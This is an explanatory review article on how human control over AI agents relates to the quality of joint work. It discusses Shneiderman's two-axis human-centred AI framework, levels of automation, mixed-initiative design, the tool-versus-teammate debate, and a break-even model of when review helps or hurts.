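# Human control over AI collaborators and the quality of joint work

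## What user control and output quality mean

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one product, such as a report, a diagnosis or a computer program. The designers of such work must decide how much the person steers, approves and corrects. Engineers long assumed that the more a machine did, the less its operator controlled. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) instead treats control and automation as separate dimensions. He argues that good design can offer high levels of both, and that people then perform better. The evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret without first defining "control" and "better".

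Suppose a city transport department needs a report on whether to replace its diesel buses. An official gives the job to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in a series of steps. The agent searches for documents, extracts the cost figures, chooses a recommendation and drafts the text. The department could require step-by-step approval, where the agent pauses after each stage and continues only once the official has accepted or changed the work so far. It could instead use final review, where the agent works without pausing and the official reads the draft before it goes to the city council. It could also use no review and send the draft to the council without anyone at the department reading it first.

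User control is the means the official has to direct, edit, interrupt, override or undo what the agent does. Step-by-step approval provides the most. The official has this control whether or not they use it, so one who clicks "accept" forty times without reading has as much as a colleague who checks every figure, but contributes much less. Perceived control is how much control the official reports having. It can exceed actual control, as when a screen full of settings barely affects the draft, or fall short of it, as when someone never finds the undo button. Human oversight means watching the agent's work to notice errors and step in. Final review is almost entirely oversight. The official can still catch a wrong price, but can no longer send the agent to a better source before it builds an argument on the bad one.

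Output quality is how good the finished report is by a stated measure, such as the share of figures that match their sources, a mark from a grader who does not know how the department produced the report, or the council's preference between two versions. A report can improve on one measure and get worse on another. For example, an official who rewrites the agent's sentences at every pause may end up with fewer wrong figures but clumsier prose. The official's hours, learning and satisfaction are not part of output quality and need their own measures.

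A recent experiment shows that users can think better of an AI without getting better results from it. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a six-by-six grid to free a red car. Players had help from a program that always finds the shortest solution. In one version they pressed a button when they wanted help and chose how many moves the program would make. In the other they set an idle period beforehand, and the program took over whenever they had been inactive for that long. Both versions had a stop button, and both charged for time and for help. Performance was comparable, but players reported a better opinion of the AI when the timer triggered the help, even if they finished with little money left. The button gave them finer control over when help came, but it led to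 neither better performance nor a better opinion of the AI. A sliding puzzle is very different from a bus report, and a good opinion of an AI is not quite the same as perceived control, but a favourable questionnaire clearly cannot replace a measure of the product.

### Levels and stages of automation

The view that control and automation trade off owes much to a technical report by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied remote control of the vehicles, sensors and mechanical arms used to find and recover objects on the seabed. Computers were starting to take over parts of this work under an operator's supervision, and Sheridan and Verplank ranked the possible divisions of labour in ten levels. In the condensed wording that Shneiderman reprints, the computer at level 1 "offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions".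 At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion "if the human approves". At level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human", and at level 10 it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

The bus report fits this list, though awkwardly. Step-by-step approval is level 5, final review looks like level 7 and no review is level 10, yet the agent does the same searching, calculating and drafting in every case. Up to level 5, the list mostly adds work for the machine, which offers options, narrows them down, recommends one and carries it out. Above that, the machine's work hardly changes, but the person has less right to refuse and to know. The list therefore combines two scales, one for the machine's work and one for the person's control. The level also depends on what counts as a step. Final review is level 7 for each search and each paragraph, but level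 5 for the report as a whole, because the official must approve it before it reaches the council.

The list still spread well beyond undersea work. Shneiderman finds the same one-dimensional thinking in the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for self-driving cars, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Automation* (2003) also includes a ranked table of levels. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

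By then he had helped to loosen the scheme. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four classes of function, often called stages:

- information acquisition (the agent finds documents on bus prices)
- information analysis (it works out the cost of each option over fifteen years)
- decision and action selection (it chooses what to recommend)
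- action implementation (it writes the report and sends it)

Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate them to different degrees. The department might let the agent gather documents unsupervised but make the recommendation itself. So it is useful to ask which part of the work a person controls, as well as how much control they have.

Shneiderman reads even this version as pointing towards full automation, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the model's own criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a level of automation first by how it affects human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the harm the resulting decisions could cause. They also warn that automation changes people's work and can add new coordination demands, so a person with less to do may still find the job harder to do well.

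Early laboratory work gave some evidence that the coordination problem is worth taking seriously. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* reports an experiment in which a person and a system generating options together did significantly worse than either did alone. Automating the choice among options lowered the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but raised performance only slightly.

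### Direct manipulation, agents and mixed initiative

The argument reached everyday software in the 1990s. Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, at two conferences in 1997. Excerpts appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. His example was FilmFinder, which showed films as dots on a chart and removed the unwanted dots within a tenth of a second when the user moved a slider for length or year. He argued that people who can predict what an interface will do can take responsibility for what they do with it.

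Maes replied that the World Wide Web was too large, disorderly and changeable to lay out on such a chart. She added that its new users had no training and that overloaded people have to delegate. Her software agents learned a user's interests and acted while the user did something else. One of them sold second-hand goods. Its owner could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, to go no lower than $9, and to hold the price until the two months were nearly up. Maes granted that the owner gives up some control, as a driver does when leaving a car with a mechanic, but she thought the time saved was worth it.

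Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" as long as the visible interface stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to subject matter, because he worked with professionals and well-ordered data, while she worked with untrained people for whom a bad suggestion did little harm. Both also blurred the difference between having control and feeling in control. Maes said users "must never feel out of control", and Shneiderman wanted automation that preserved "their sense of control". Neither presented an experiment comparing the two approaches. Shneiderman closed by calling for such tests, with user performance on realistic tasks ahead of satisfaction.

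Two years later, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed combining the approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, control over the next step of the work passes back and forth between person and machine. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, built a prototype called LookOut that scanned each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

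The choice rests on expected utility, the average value of an action weighted by how likely each outcome is. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, then:

value of acting = *p* × (value of wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (value of unwanted help)

A matching sum gives the value of doing nothing, and the system acts when *p* is high enough to make acting worth more. Suppose that help is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0.1 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wanted help and 1 if not. Acting and doing nothing are then worth the same at *p* = 0.6. Asking first is a compromise, worth perhaps 0.8 if the user wanted help and 0.7 if not. The system then does best to do nothing when *p* is below about 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. Interruptions are more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold for acting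 rises.

LookOut's users could set these values or thresholds, and could call up the service or dismiss it at any time. If the program could not identify a day for the meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, on the principle that a less specific but correct action is better than a precise wrong guess. Users could therefore control the rule for when the program acted, a kind of control that does not fit obviously into the ten levels. But how well the rule works depends on the values that go into it. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they were ready for help, which is relevant to when the service should act, but did not test whether they ended up with better schedules.

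### Augmentation, synergy and effect size

Whether joint work is "better" depends on what it is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two comparisons. Human augmentation means that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that they do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

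One experiment they discuss shows that a combination can meet one standard but not the other. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake after seeing an AI's prediction. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The combination did 14 percentage points better than people alone, which is augmentation, but 4 points worse than the AI alone, so there was no synergy. In the same design with pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is both augmentation and synergy.

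Augmentation is the relevant test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation and a person will do the work anyway. An organisation free to choose needs synergy, because without it the organisation would do better to give the task to whichever of the person or the AI performs better alone. The distinction matters for control because "AI alone" means that no person reviews the output. When a combination scores below the AI alone, as with the hotel reviews, the person's part in the decision has lowered the quality of the result. Neither test compares one amount of control with another, so if the bus report showed augmentation under both step-by-step approval and final review, the department would still not know which to adopt.

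Researchers who pool many experiments need a common unit, and here they usually use Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction because this ratio is biased upward in small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the first group did better by half a standard deviation. For measures such as time or errors, where lower is better, analysts reverse the sign so that a positive *g* always means an improvement.

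The latest pooled results in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) show augmentation on average but no synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that a shared unit lets readers compare the sizes of effects, but that a gain in speed may still be worth more or less in practice than an equally large gain in accuracy or creativity. For example, a department that gets its bus report half a standard deviation sooner has gained something different from one whose report is half a standard deviation more accurate.

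### The question in testable form

Shneiderman claims that high human control combined with high automation improves human performance. A fair test of the effect of control keeps the model, its tools and the task the same and varies only what people can do to the agent's work, ideally by assigning them to the arrangements at random. Otherwise, a better report may simply reflect a better model. The test needs a measure of quality chosen in advance and a separate record of the time people spent. It also has to report who took part, because a transport economist and a new recruit may use the same power to override the agent very differently, and who judged the result, because the official who shaped the report and the council that must act on it may want different things from it.

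## Shneiderman's framework for human-centred AI

Shneiderman describes the older view as a line with human control at one end and computer automation at the other, and admits that his own textbook included this line. In his 2020 paper, he replaces it with a square, in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. A product can then be high on both, low on both, or high on only one.

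### Four quadrants and two danger zones

For tasks that are complex, poorly understood and different each time, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for the top right of the square, where automation and human control are both high. He also puts some everyday products there, such as lifts. Passengers choose a floor and watch a display of their progress, while software decides where to send each car and keeps the doors shut between floors. Firefighters can override the software.

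The bottom-right quadrant, with high automation and low control, holds airbags, pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and anti-lock brakes. These have to act before a person could respond, so Shneiderman deliberately gives the user little control. He asks instead for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. The top left, with high control and low automation, holds cycling, baking and playing the piano, where people want to build a skill and enjoy using it. The bottom left, where both are low, holds simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, and also land mines.

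Shneiderman writes that the goal is "often, but not always" the top right, where human control and automation are both high, so he does not claim that more control is always better. For example, an airbag would be useless if it waited for the driver's approval.

He also marks two danger zones at the edges of the square. Excessive automation lies at the far right, and his main example is MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX that relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two crashes killed 346 people. The other danger zone is excessive human control, where people are free to make fatal mistakes. To prevent these, Shneiderman recommends interlocks, which make a product safer by taking a choice away from the user and blocking an action until it is safe.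 Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test, and a jet's reverse thrusters engage only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

Later accounts sometimes enlarge the danger zones. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) equates over-automation with any combination of high automation and low control, and over-control with the reverse. That would make an airbag a case of over-automation and a piano a case of over-control. Shneiderman more sensibly limits the danger zones to excessive automation and excessive control, but he gives no way to tell excessive from high. The amount of automation cannot be the only criterion, because an airbag is at least as automatic as MCAS. The difference is that the pilots, unlike a driver in a crash, might have had time to step in if they had known what the system was and how to switch it off.

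### Pain relief in four designs

Shneiderman's fullest example is patient-controlled analgesia, in which patients with severe pain, such as after surgery, decide when to take more medicine. He sketches one design for each quadrant.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger to control the size, frequency and total of the doses. An interlock blocks a new dose for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more. Sensors and machine learning choose a dose that suits the patient and the illness, and prevent an overdose. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices. |
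| **Low human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals. | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

The example gives a specific reason why control might improve the result. As Shneiderman points out, the sensors in the bottom-right design cannot detect how much pain the patient feels. Patients can signal their pain by squeezing the trigger.

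But the patient in the top-right design has less control than the patient in the top-left one. Both decide when to ask for relief, but only the top-left patient decides how much to take. In the top-right design, hospital staff hold some of the human control because they can step in from the control centre. Shneiderman rates human control "high" in both designs because he combines control over different choices and control held by different people.

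Shneiderman cites a 2001 source to report that patient-controlled devices relieve pain safely and effectively when hospitals design and manage them well. He does not compare results across the four designs, so the example shows how a top-right device could work, but not that it would relieve pain better than a simple trigger with a lockout.

### The Prometheus Principles and the camera

To get both control and automation into one interface, Shneiderman proposes six "Prometheus Principles", named after the Greek god who gave people fire. They build on the direct manipulation he defended in the 1990s:

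- consistent interfaces, which let users form, express and revise their intentions
- a continuous display of the relevant objects and actions
- rapid actions that users can take in small steps and reverse
- feedback that acknowledges each action
- progress indicators
- reports that confirm when a job is complete

A phone camera follows most of them. The software does much of the work, and the user can see its effects and correct the ones that matter. Before taking a picture, the user sees roughly what the result will be, and the image changes smoothly as they move or zoom. The software sets the focus and aperture, steadies the image and adjusts for the light. The user can leave the flash on automatic or override it, choose a portrait or panorama mode, and crop or brighten the picture afterwards. If the camera focuses on a bush in front of a person, the user can touch the person on the screen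 to shift the focus.

The camera is a persuasive example, but an unusually easy case. A photographer can spot a mistake at a glance and correct it with one touch, and a bad picture does little harm. The transport official from the previous section has a harder job. The official can't tell from a well-written draft that the agent took its fuel price from an outdated table, and replacing the figure may mean redoing the whole cost comparison. A progress bar and a completion notice would satisfy two of the principles without helping the official find the error.

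Michael Muller, a researcher at IBM, describes this problem more generally in *Preserving Human Agency and Accountability in Human-AI Teaming*. He says that people start something like a batch job and get back a summary. They are beginning to see the steps, but see less of the data between steps. To apply Shneiderman's principles to a report-writing agent, a designer would have to show that intermediate work, such as the chosen sources and extracted figures, in a form the official could check quickly.

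### Reliable, safe and trustworthy systems

Shneiderman's goal is to make systems "reliable, safe and trustworthy", and he assigns each quality to a different group. Engineers make a system reliable by keeping audit trails (comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder), running benchmark tests, and continually checking the data for errors and bias. Managers make it safe by inviting staff to report problems, reviewing failures and near misses, and publishing what they find. Independent bodies make it trustworthy. These include regulators, standards organisations, auditors, and insurers that pay compensation when something goes wrong. Shneiderman prefers "trustworthy" to "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it.

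In the bus example, the agent would log each search and calculation. The department would investigate any wrong figure that reached the council, and an outside auditor might check a sample of reports. These measures could improve the reports without giving the official more control over the agent. Shneiderman accepts that systems with little human control can also become reliable, safe and trustworthy. This complicates any test of his ideas, because if an organisation adopted his whole programme and its results improved, the testing and auditing might be the cause, with user control adding little.

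His 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*, expands this part of the argument. In his summary, fifteen recommendations adapt existing practices in software engineering, management and independent oversight to AI. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) adds that the layers of oversight extend up to government regulation. The book also contrasts four pairs of design metaphors. Shneiderman prefers "supertools" to intelligent agents, remotely operated "tele-bots" to robot teammates, control centres to "assured autonomy", and "active appliances" to social robots. His 2021 slides illustrate the four he prefers with the Bloomberg terminal, the Mars rovers, hospital control rooms and dishwashers.

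The HFES reviewer liked the book and noted that its main parts end with a "skeptic's corner" that answers objections. But the reviewer found the book repetitive and wanted more references to recent human factors research. This gap is significant because human factors researchers have spent decades measuring how people perform when they supervise automation.

Not everyone who uses the term "human-centred AI" puts control first. In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Pyae (2025) asked 120 AI practitioners and experts to rate the importance of 26 attributes on a seven-point scale. "Human values" had the highest average rating, at 5.91. "Human control" averaged 5.38, with a standard deviation of 1.45, so opinions varied widely. A product described as human-centred may therefore offer much less control than Shneiderman intends.

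### The performance claim

Shneiderman makes a weaker and a stronger claim about performance in his paper's abstract. He begins by saying that well-designed technologies with high human control and high automation "can increase human performance", and ends by saying that achieving the framework's goals "will dramatically increase human performance". The abstract of the published journal version has the same wording.

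A single good product is enough to establish the "can" version, and the phone camera probably does. The "will" version is a prediction about systems in general and needs much more evidence. Both versions lack a stated comparison. If the comparison is with a person working without the technology, the claim is about human augmentation, and the automation could account for the entire gain. "Well-designed" also needs to be defined in advance, because otherwise a defender of the claim can dismiss any disappointing system as badly designed.

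The paper supports the claim with examples and design reasoning, and reports no experiment. The examples are pain relief devices, thermostats, car features, home appliances, lifts and cameras. The reasoning is that people and computers have different strengths, so designs that use both should do better. Shneiderman also cites accidents that he attributes to too much automation, and critics who find that people spend extra effort monitoring autonomous systems and often perform worse. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but he says that he selected positive examples and that many real designs are flawed, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often the same approach fails.

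It is also unclear which products count as evidence. Shneiderman places anti-lock brakes and automatic transmissions in the bottom-right quadrant, then later lists both as examples of high control and high automation. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human-AI collaboration, describes a word processor with a spell-checker as low in both automation and control, whereas Shneiderman presents spell checking as automation that preserves the user's control. Nobody can test a claim about a quadrant when the same product can be placed in different ones. Shneiderman recognises the problem and calls for "objective measures of the levels of control and autonomy" for different kinds of task, and for rigorous testing of designs.

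### Whether the two axes are independent

Real products exist in all four quadrants, so control and automation are different things. This does not prove that a designer can automate more of a particular task without reducing anyone's control, though some accounts of the framework suggest that this is possible. For example, *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which applies the framework to teacher training, describes control and automation as "independent dimensions".

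Shneiderman's later writing is more precise about how the two fit together. *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (Shneiderman, 2022) explains that people and machines can share control by making different decisions. A photographer chooses the composition and the moment, and the camera chooses the aperture. People and machines can also control the same system on different timescales. A Mars rover steers around rocks by itself, while controllers on Earth choose its longer-term destinations. In aviation, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane from minute to minute, and airline managers plan maintenance from week to week. The division can change as machines improve, as it did over the decades in which automatic transmissions became better than most drivers at changing gear.

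In the same essay he divides driving into separate tasks. People mostly choose the route, parking can be highly automated, and a driver needs full control when an emergency vehicle approaches. A car can be high on both axes because the driver controls some decisions and the car makes others. For any one decision, however, either the person or the machine has the final say. If the controllers let the rover choose its path around a rock, for example, they give up control of that path unless they can override the rover's choice. An override is of little use to someone who does not know there was a choice to make.

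In the bus report, the official might control the goal (the question and the criteria for answering it), the steps (the sources and assumptions) or the final result (whether to accept, edit or reject the draft). Under final review, the official controls the goal and the result but leaves the steps to the agent. Suppose the agent ignores an important maintenance study because the only copy is a poor scan. The official could reject the draft but would see no reason to. A single score for "human control" would not show this, because two arrangements with the same score could leave quite different decisions to the agent.

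Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an AI agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on military uses of AI, describes a range of ways to direct a system, from controlling it manually, to programming its settings, to choosing from a "playbook" of preset behaviours, to providing only a goal. Broader instructions could reduce the operator's workload, but the committee warns that the operator may also understand less of what is happening and be slower to see that something needs correcting.

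Shneiderman's framework defines automation and human control as separate axes, but changes on one can affect the other. Automation can weaken a person's control even when the interface keeps all the same controls. The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group's conditions for meaningful human control: freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An agent that makes hundreds of decisions in a minute may leave the first two conditions intact while making the others much harder to meet.

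Shneiderman acknowledges that automation and human control sometimes conflict directly. He asks whether cars should prevent drivers from going more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. Taking this control away from drivers would save many lives, but it would also restrict a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

The committee also defends the older levels of automation, which it says people misread as implying a conflict between human and machine control. It agrees with the human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley that the levels show how people and machines can share a particular function, and that the level can change over time. *Designing by Degree*, a study of an uncrewed naval vessel, suggests how designers might combine the two approaches. It compared delegating every stage of a decision as a task, delegating every stage as a goal, and mixing levels across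 the stages. The experts who evaluated the designs thought the mixed version best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities, but they did not measure performance at sea.

### Tool or teammate

Shneiderman also objects to the way designers talk about AI, writing in 2020 that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He thinks the teammate metaphor encourages designers to imitate people, when they could make better use of distinctive computer features such as advanced sensors and information-rich displays. He also worries about responsibility, and argues in *Human Centered AI* (2021) that putting autonomy first increases the danger of hidden bias in decisions about mortgages, jobs and parole. He believes people should steer AI instead of accepting decisions they cannot see or direct.

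*On AI Anthropomorphism* contrasts two error messages. In the first, a chatbot apologises for being unable to help. The second states plainly that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to answer such requests, which makes it clear that a company made the decision.

Others share Shneiderman's view. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni says in *Can AI Make the Team*, in Communications of the ACM, that it is a mistake to anthropomorphise AI by calling it a partner. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes another supporter, Sarkar, who observes that nobody talks about collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer.

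The National Academies committee rejected Shneiderman's argument. The committee defines a team as a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. A map that a soldier relies on has no role of its own, but a search dog does, and soldiers and rescue workers have long worked with animals. The committee concludes that an AI system can be a teammate without being human-like or having the same authority as a person. It also judges that teaming does not imply any loss of human control, because who is in charge is a separate question from who is on the team.

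The committee argues that more capable systems need more coordination. Researchers have studied for decades how team members anticipate each other's needs, share information and cover for one another, and the committee wants designers to use their findings. It accepts that AI systems in 2022 were far from being effective teammates, but thinks it is useful to state what they would have to do to become so.

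McCarthy reports two further criticisms of the tool view. Its supporters tend to confuse a teammate *of* humans with a human-like teammate, and their examples, such as cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, are too simple. The first criticism is largely right. Much of Shneiderman's case is against machines that imitate people, and the committee also considers human-like features misleading. In *Tools or Teammates?*, McCarthy (2023) welcomed a suggestion by Nancy Cooke, who studies teams, to think of machine teammates as members of another species. The second criticism is only partly fair, since Shneiderman also discusses Mars rovers and airline operations. But those examples are about dividing up responsibilities, and they reveal little about how a person and a machine might work out an unclear problem together.

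*Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) accepts AI as a teammate provided that humans stay in charge, a middle position close to what the committee recommends. Shneiderman could agree with much of the paper if it dropped the word "teammate". The remaining disagreement is mostly about initiative, meaning who directs the next step of the work. McCarthy quotes a summary of how people should use a supertool, which is to "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A supertool for the bus report would wait for the official to choose, while a teammate might interrupt to point out that two of the council's criteria conflict, or start on a missing cost table without being asked. The official could have the same power to overrule either, so a useful experiment would keep that power constant and vary only whether the agent can take the initiative.

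The committee describes an experiment that shows how demanding the teammate role is. Two people and a synthetic teammate controlled a remotely piloted aircraft in a simulation. The synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted language, but it did not anticipate what information the people needed, so they had to ask for it, which delayed the work. After a while they picked up its habits, and the whole crew's coordination broke down. The research dates from 2016 to 2018. Today's language models converse far more fluently, but that does not guarantee that they will offer information at the right time. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on decision support, found that fluent output often increases people's trust without improving their decisions.

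Hoffa (2026), in *Teammate or tool?*, notes that Asana and Microsoft already present their AI agents as teammates. *What's in a Name?* (2026) warns that use of the term has outpaced the evidence about its effects. That research concerns how calling an AI a teammate, a support or a tool affects people's acceptance of it, not the quality of their joint work.

Some researchers would rather drop both metaphors. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick" for a system that does work and helps others do it. McCarthy describes a larger group who study "joint activity" and judge the person and the machine by their combined performance. He cites a study in which chemists identified compounds with certain properties about 66% of the time and a machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data collection, accuracy rose to about 76%. This is synergy as defined in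 the previous section, and the chemists achieved it by directing one step of the machine's work. McCarthy does not say whether they thought of the machine as a tool or a teammate, and the result does not depend on it.

### Shneiderman on AI agents in 2026

In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) objects to the word "agent", which he thinks has made computers seem like people. He told the information scientist Chirag Shah that only humans have goals and intentions, and that any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)".

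Shah agreed about what computers are, but thought "just a tool" understated their effects. He argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, and make it harder to tell who is accountable. He attributed these effects to companies deploying AI systems as if they had agency, and thought "supertool" described them better.

Shneiderman proposes a text box with control panels instead of a conversation with an agent. He notes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users do not know about. His interface would display possible goals, styles, tones and formats as buttons, menus and sliders, with AI setting the defaults and making recommendations. Users could recognise options instead of having to think of them, and could easily reverse their choices. He believes that more people would take on ambitious tasks as a result and that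 experts would become "SuperExperts", but he reports no trial of the design.

Control panels suit choices that a designer can foresee. The transport official could use one to set the report's length, its intended readers and the number of years over which to compare costs, and could change these settings after seeing a draft. A designer would find it much harder to provide a button for a problem that comes up halfway through, such as two contradictory price lists. Ryen White, a researcher whose work on search agents Shneiderman had discussed in the keynote, wrote to him afterwards that a key question is how people can stay in control and keep learning while they benefit from automation. White found questions of control especially interesting now that AI is starting to take on long, complex tasks. Shah suggested that the next step should perhaps be a competition to design a search interface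 that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box, instead of another framework paper.

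## Why control can raise or lower the quality of joint work

Anyone who can correct an AI agent's work can also damage it. Shneiderman recognises this risk when he describes a zone of excessive human control, where interlocks block fatal mistakes. But much of the damage people do in joint work is smaller and harder to block. An official might replace a correct battery price with an outdated one, or spend so long approving the agent's searches that they barely read the recommendation.

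### What a person can add

Control most obviously improves joint work by letting people catch errors. An official who knows the city's depots may notice that the agent has counted charging points that the contractor never built. People can also supply information the agent had no way to know. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists the user's context, preferences and expertise, and adds that oversight helps when requirements change or something unexpected happens. If nobody told the agent that the council would pay more for quieter buses, its recommendation can be wrong even when every figure in the draft is correct.

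Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, doubts that anyone can put everything they want into the first instruction, because some of what experts know is tacit, which means they learned it from experience and can't fully put it into words. Experts who try an instruction and read the response see where it departs from their own judgement, and so learn what they should have asked for. For example, the official may realise only on reading a draft that the council will want winter running costs shown separately. Weiss offers theory and a made-up example instead of measurements, but the argument gives a reason to expect control during the work to help more than a longer instruction at the start.

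Mistakes are also easier to correct early on. In the bus report, an outdated price table takes less work to replace at step two than after the agent has built a cost comparison on it. Small chances of error also add up over many steps. If the report takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong step ruins it, the whole report will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people should supervise agents as they run, partly because reviewing the output alone does not reliably catch the agents' errors.

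### What control can cost

Supervising a running agent is hard work. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents generating reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages between components faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users have to follow this output while pursuing their own goals and judging whether each step is accurate and safe. As their attention declines, they may start to approve requests without looking closely, which researchers call approval fatigue (discussed in a later section).

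Checking also takes time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a reviewer can find an error in an AI system's analysis only if they already know the correct analysis or work it out themselves. A full review would therefore use up the time that automation saved. This is true of some parts of the bus report. The official has to think through much of the comparison again to judge whether the agent was right to leave out hydrogen buses, but can check the price of diesel just by opening the table that the agent cited. The objection is therefore stronger for judgements than for facts, and a designer can weaken it by making more of the work quick to check.

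Finally, people sometimes change AI output that was right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and bias. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that resisting an AI's advice helps when the advice is wrong and hurts when it is right, and recommends measuring the two cases separately. A single accuracy score could hide a large gain and a large loss that cancel out.

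### A break-even model

The following model is this reference's own illustration of how those gains and losses balance. Suppose that each of the agent's outputs is either right or wrong, and that the agent is right with probability *p*. A reviewer looks at every output, fixes a share *d* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The outputs that are right after the review are the right ones that the reviewer did not spoil, plus the wrong ones that the reviewer fixed:

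final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

Without a review, accuracy is simply *p*. The review therefore changes accuracy by (1 − *p*)*d* − *pf*, which is a gain only when:

*p* < *d* / (*d* + *f*)

If a reviewer fixes half of the wrong figures and spoils a tenth of the right ones, then *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. When the agent gets 60 out of 100 figures right, the reviewer fixes 20 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the right ones, which leaves 74 right. When the agent gets 95 right, the reviewer fixes 2.5 errors on average but spoils 9.5 correct figures, which leaves 88 right. The reviewer is equally careful and has the same powers in both cases. An experiment on planning with AI agents, described in a later section, fits this pattern.

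The threshold depends heavily on how often the reviewer spoils good work. In the table, a second reviewer catches just as many errors as this one but spoils only 2% of correct outputs, which raises the threshold to about 0.96.

| Agent's accuracy alone | After review, spoiling 10% of right outputs | After review, spoiling 2% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 62% |
| 60% | 74% | 79% |
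| 79% | 82% | 88% |
| 95% | 88% | 96% |

A reviewer who is no more accurate than the agent can still improve the result by stepping in selectively. By contrast, suppose a reviewer ignores the agent and redoes every item, getting the same share *h* right whether or not the agent did. Then *d* = *h* and *f* = 1 − *h*, so the threshold is *h*, and the review helps only if the person is more accurate than the agent. Human-AI synergy requires the joint result to be better than what the person would have achieved alone, as well as better than the agent's.

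*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy that is possible when people follow an AI's recommendations at a given rate. In its example, overriding only wrong recommendations gives 100% accuracy, while overriding the same number of correct ones gives 33.3%. How often people use their control is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it.

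The values of *d* and *f* in the example are not far from those measured in *EduPanel* (2026), a study in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so *d* depends on the size of the error. The real *d* could be well below 44%, because the experts often recognised a bad rating without changing their own.

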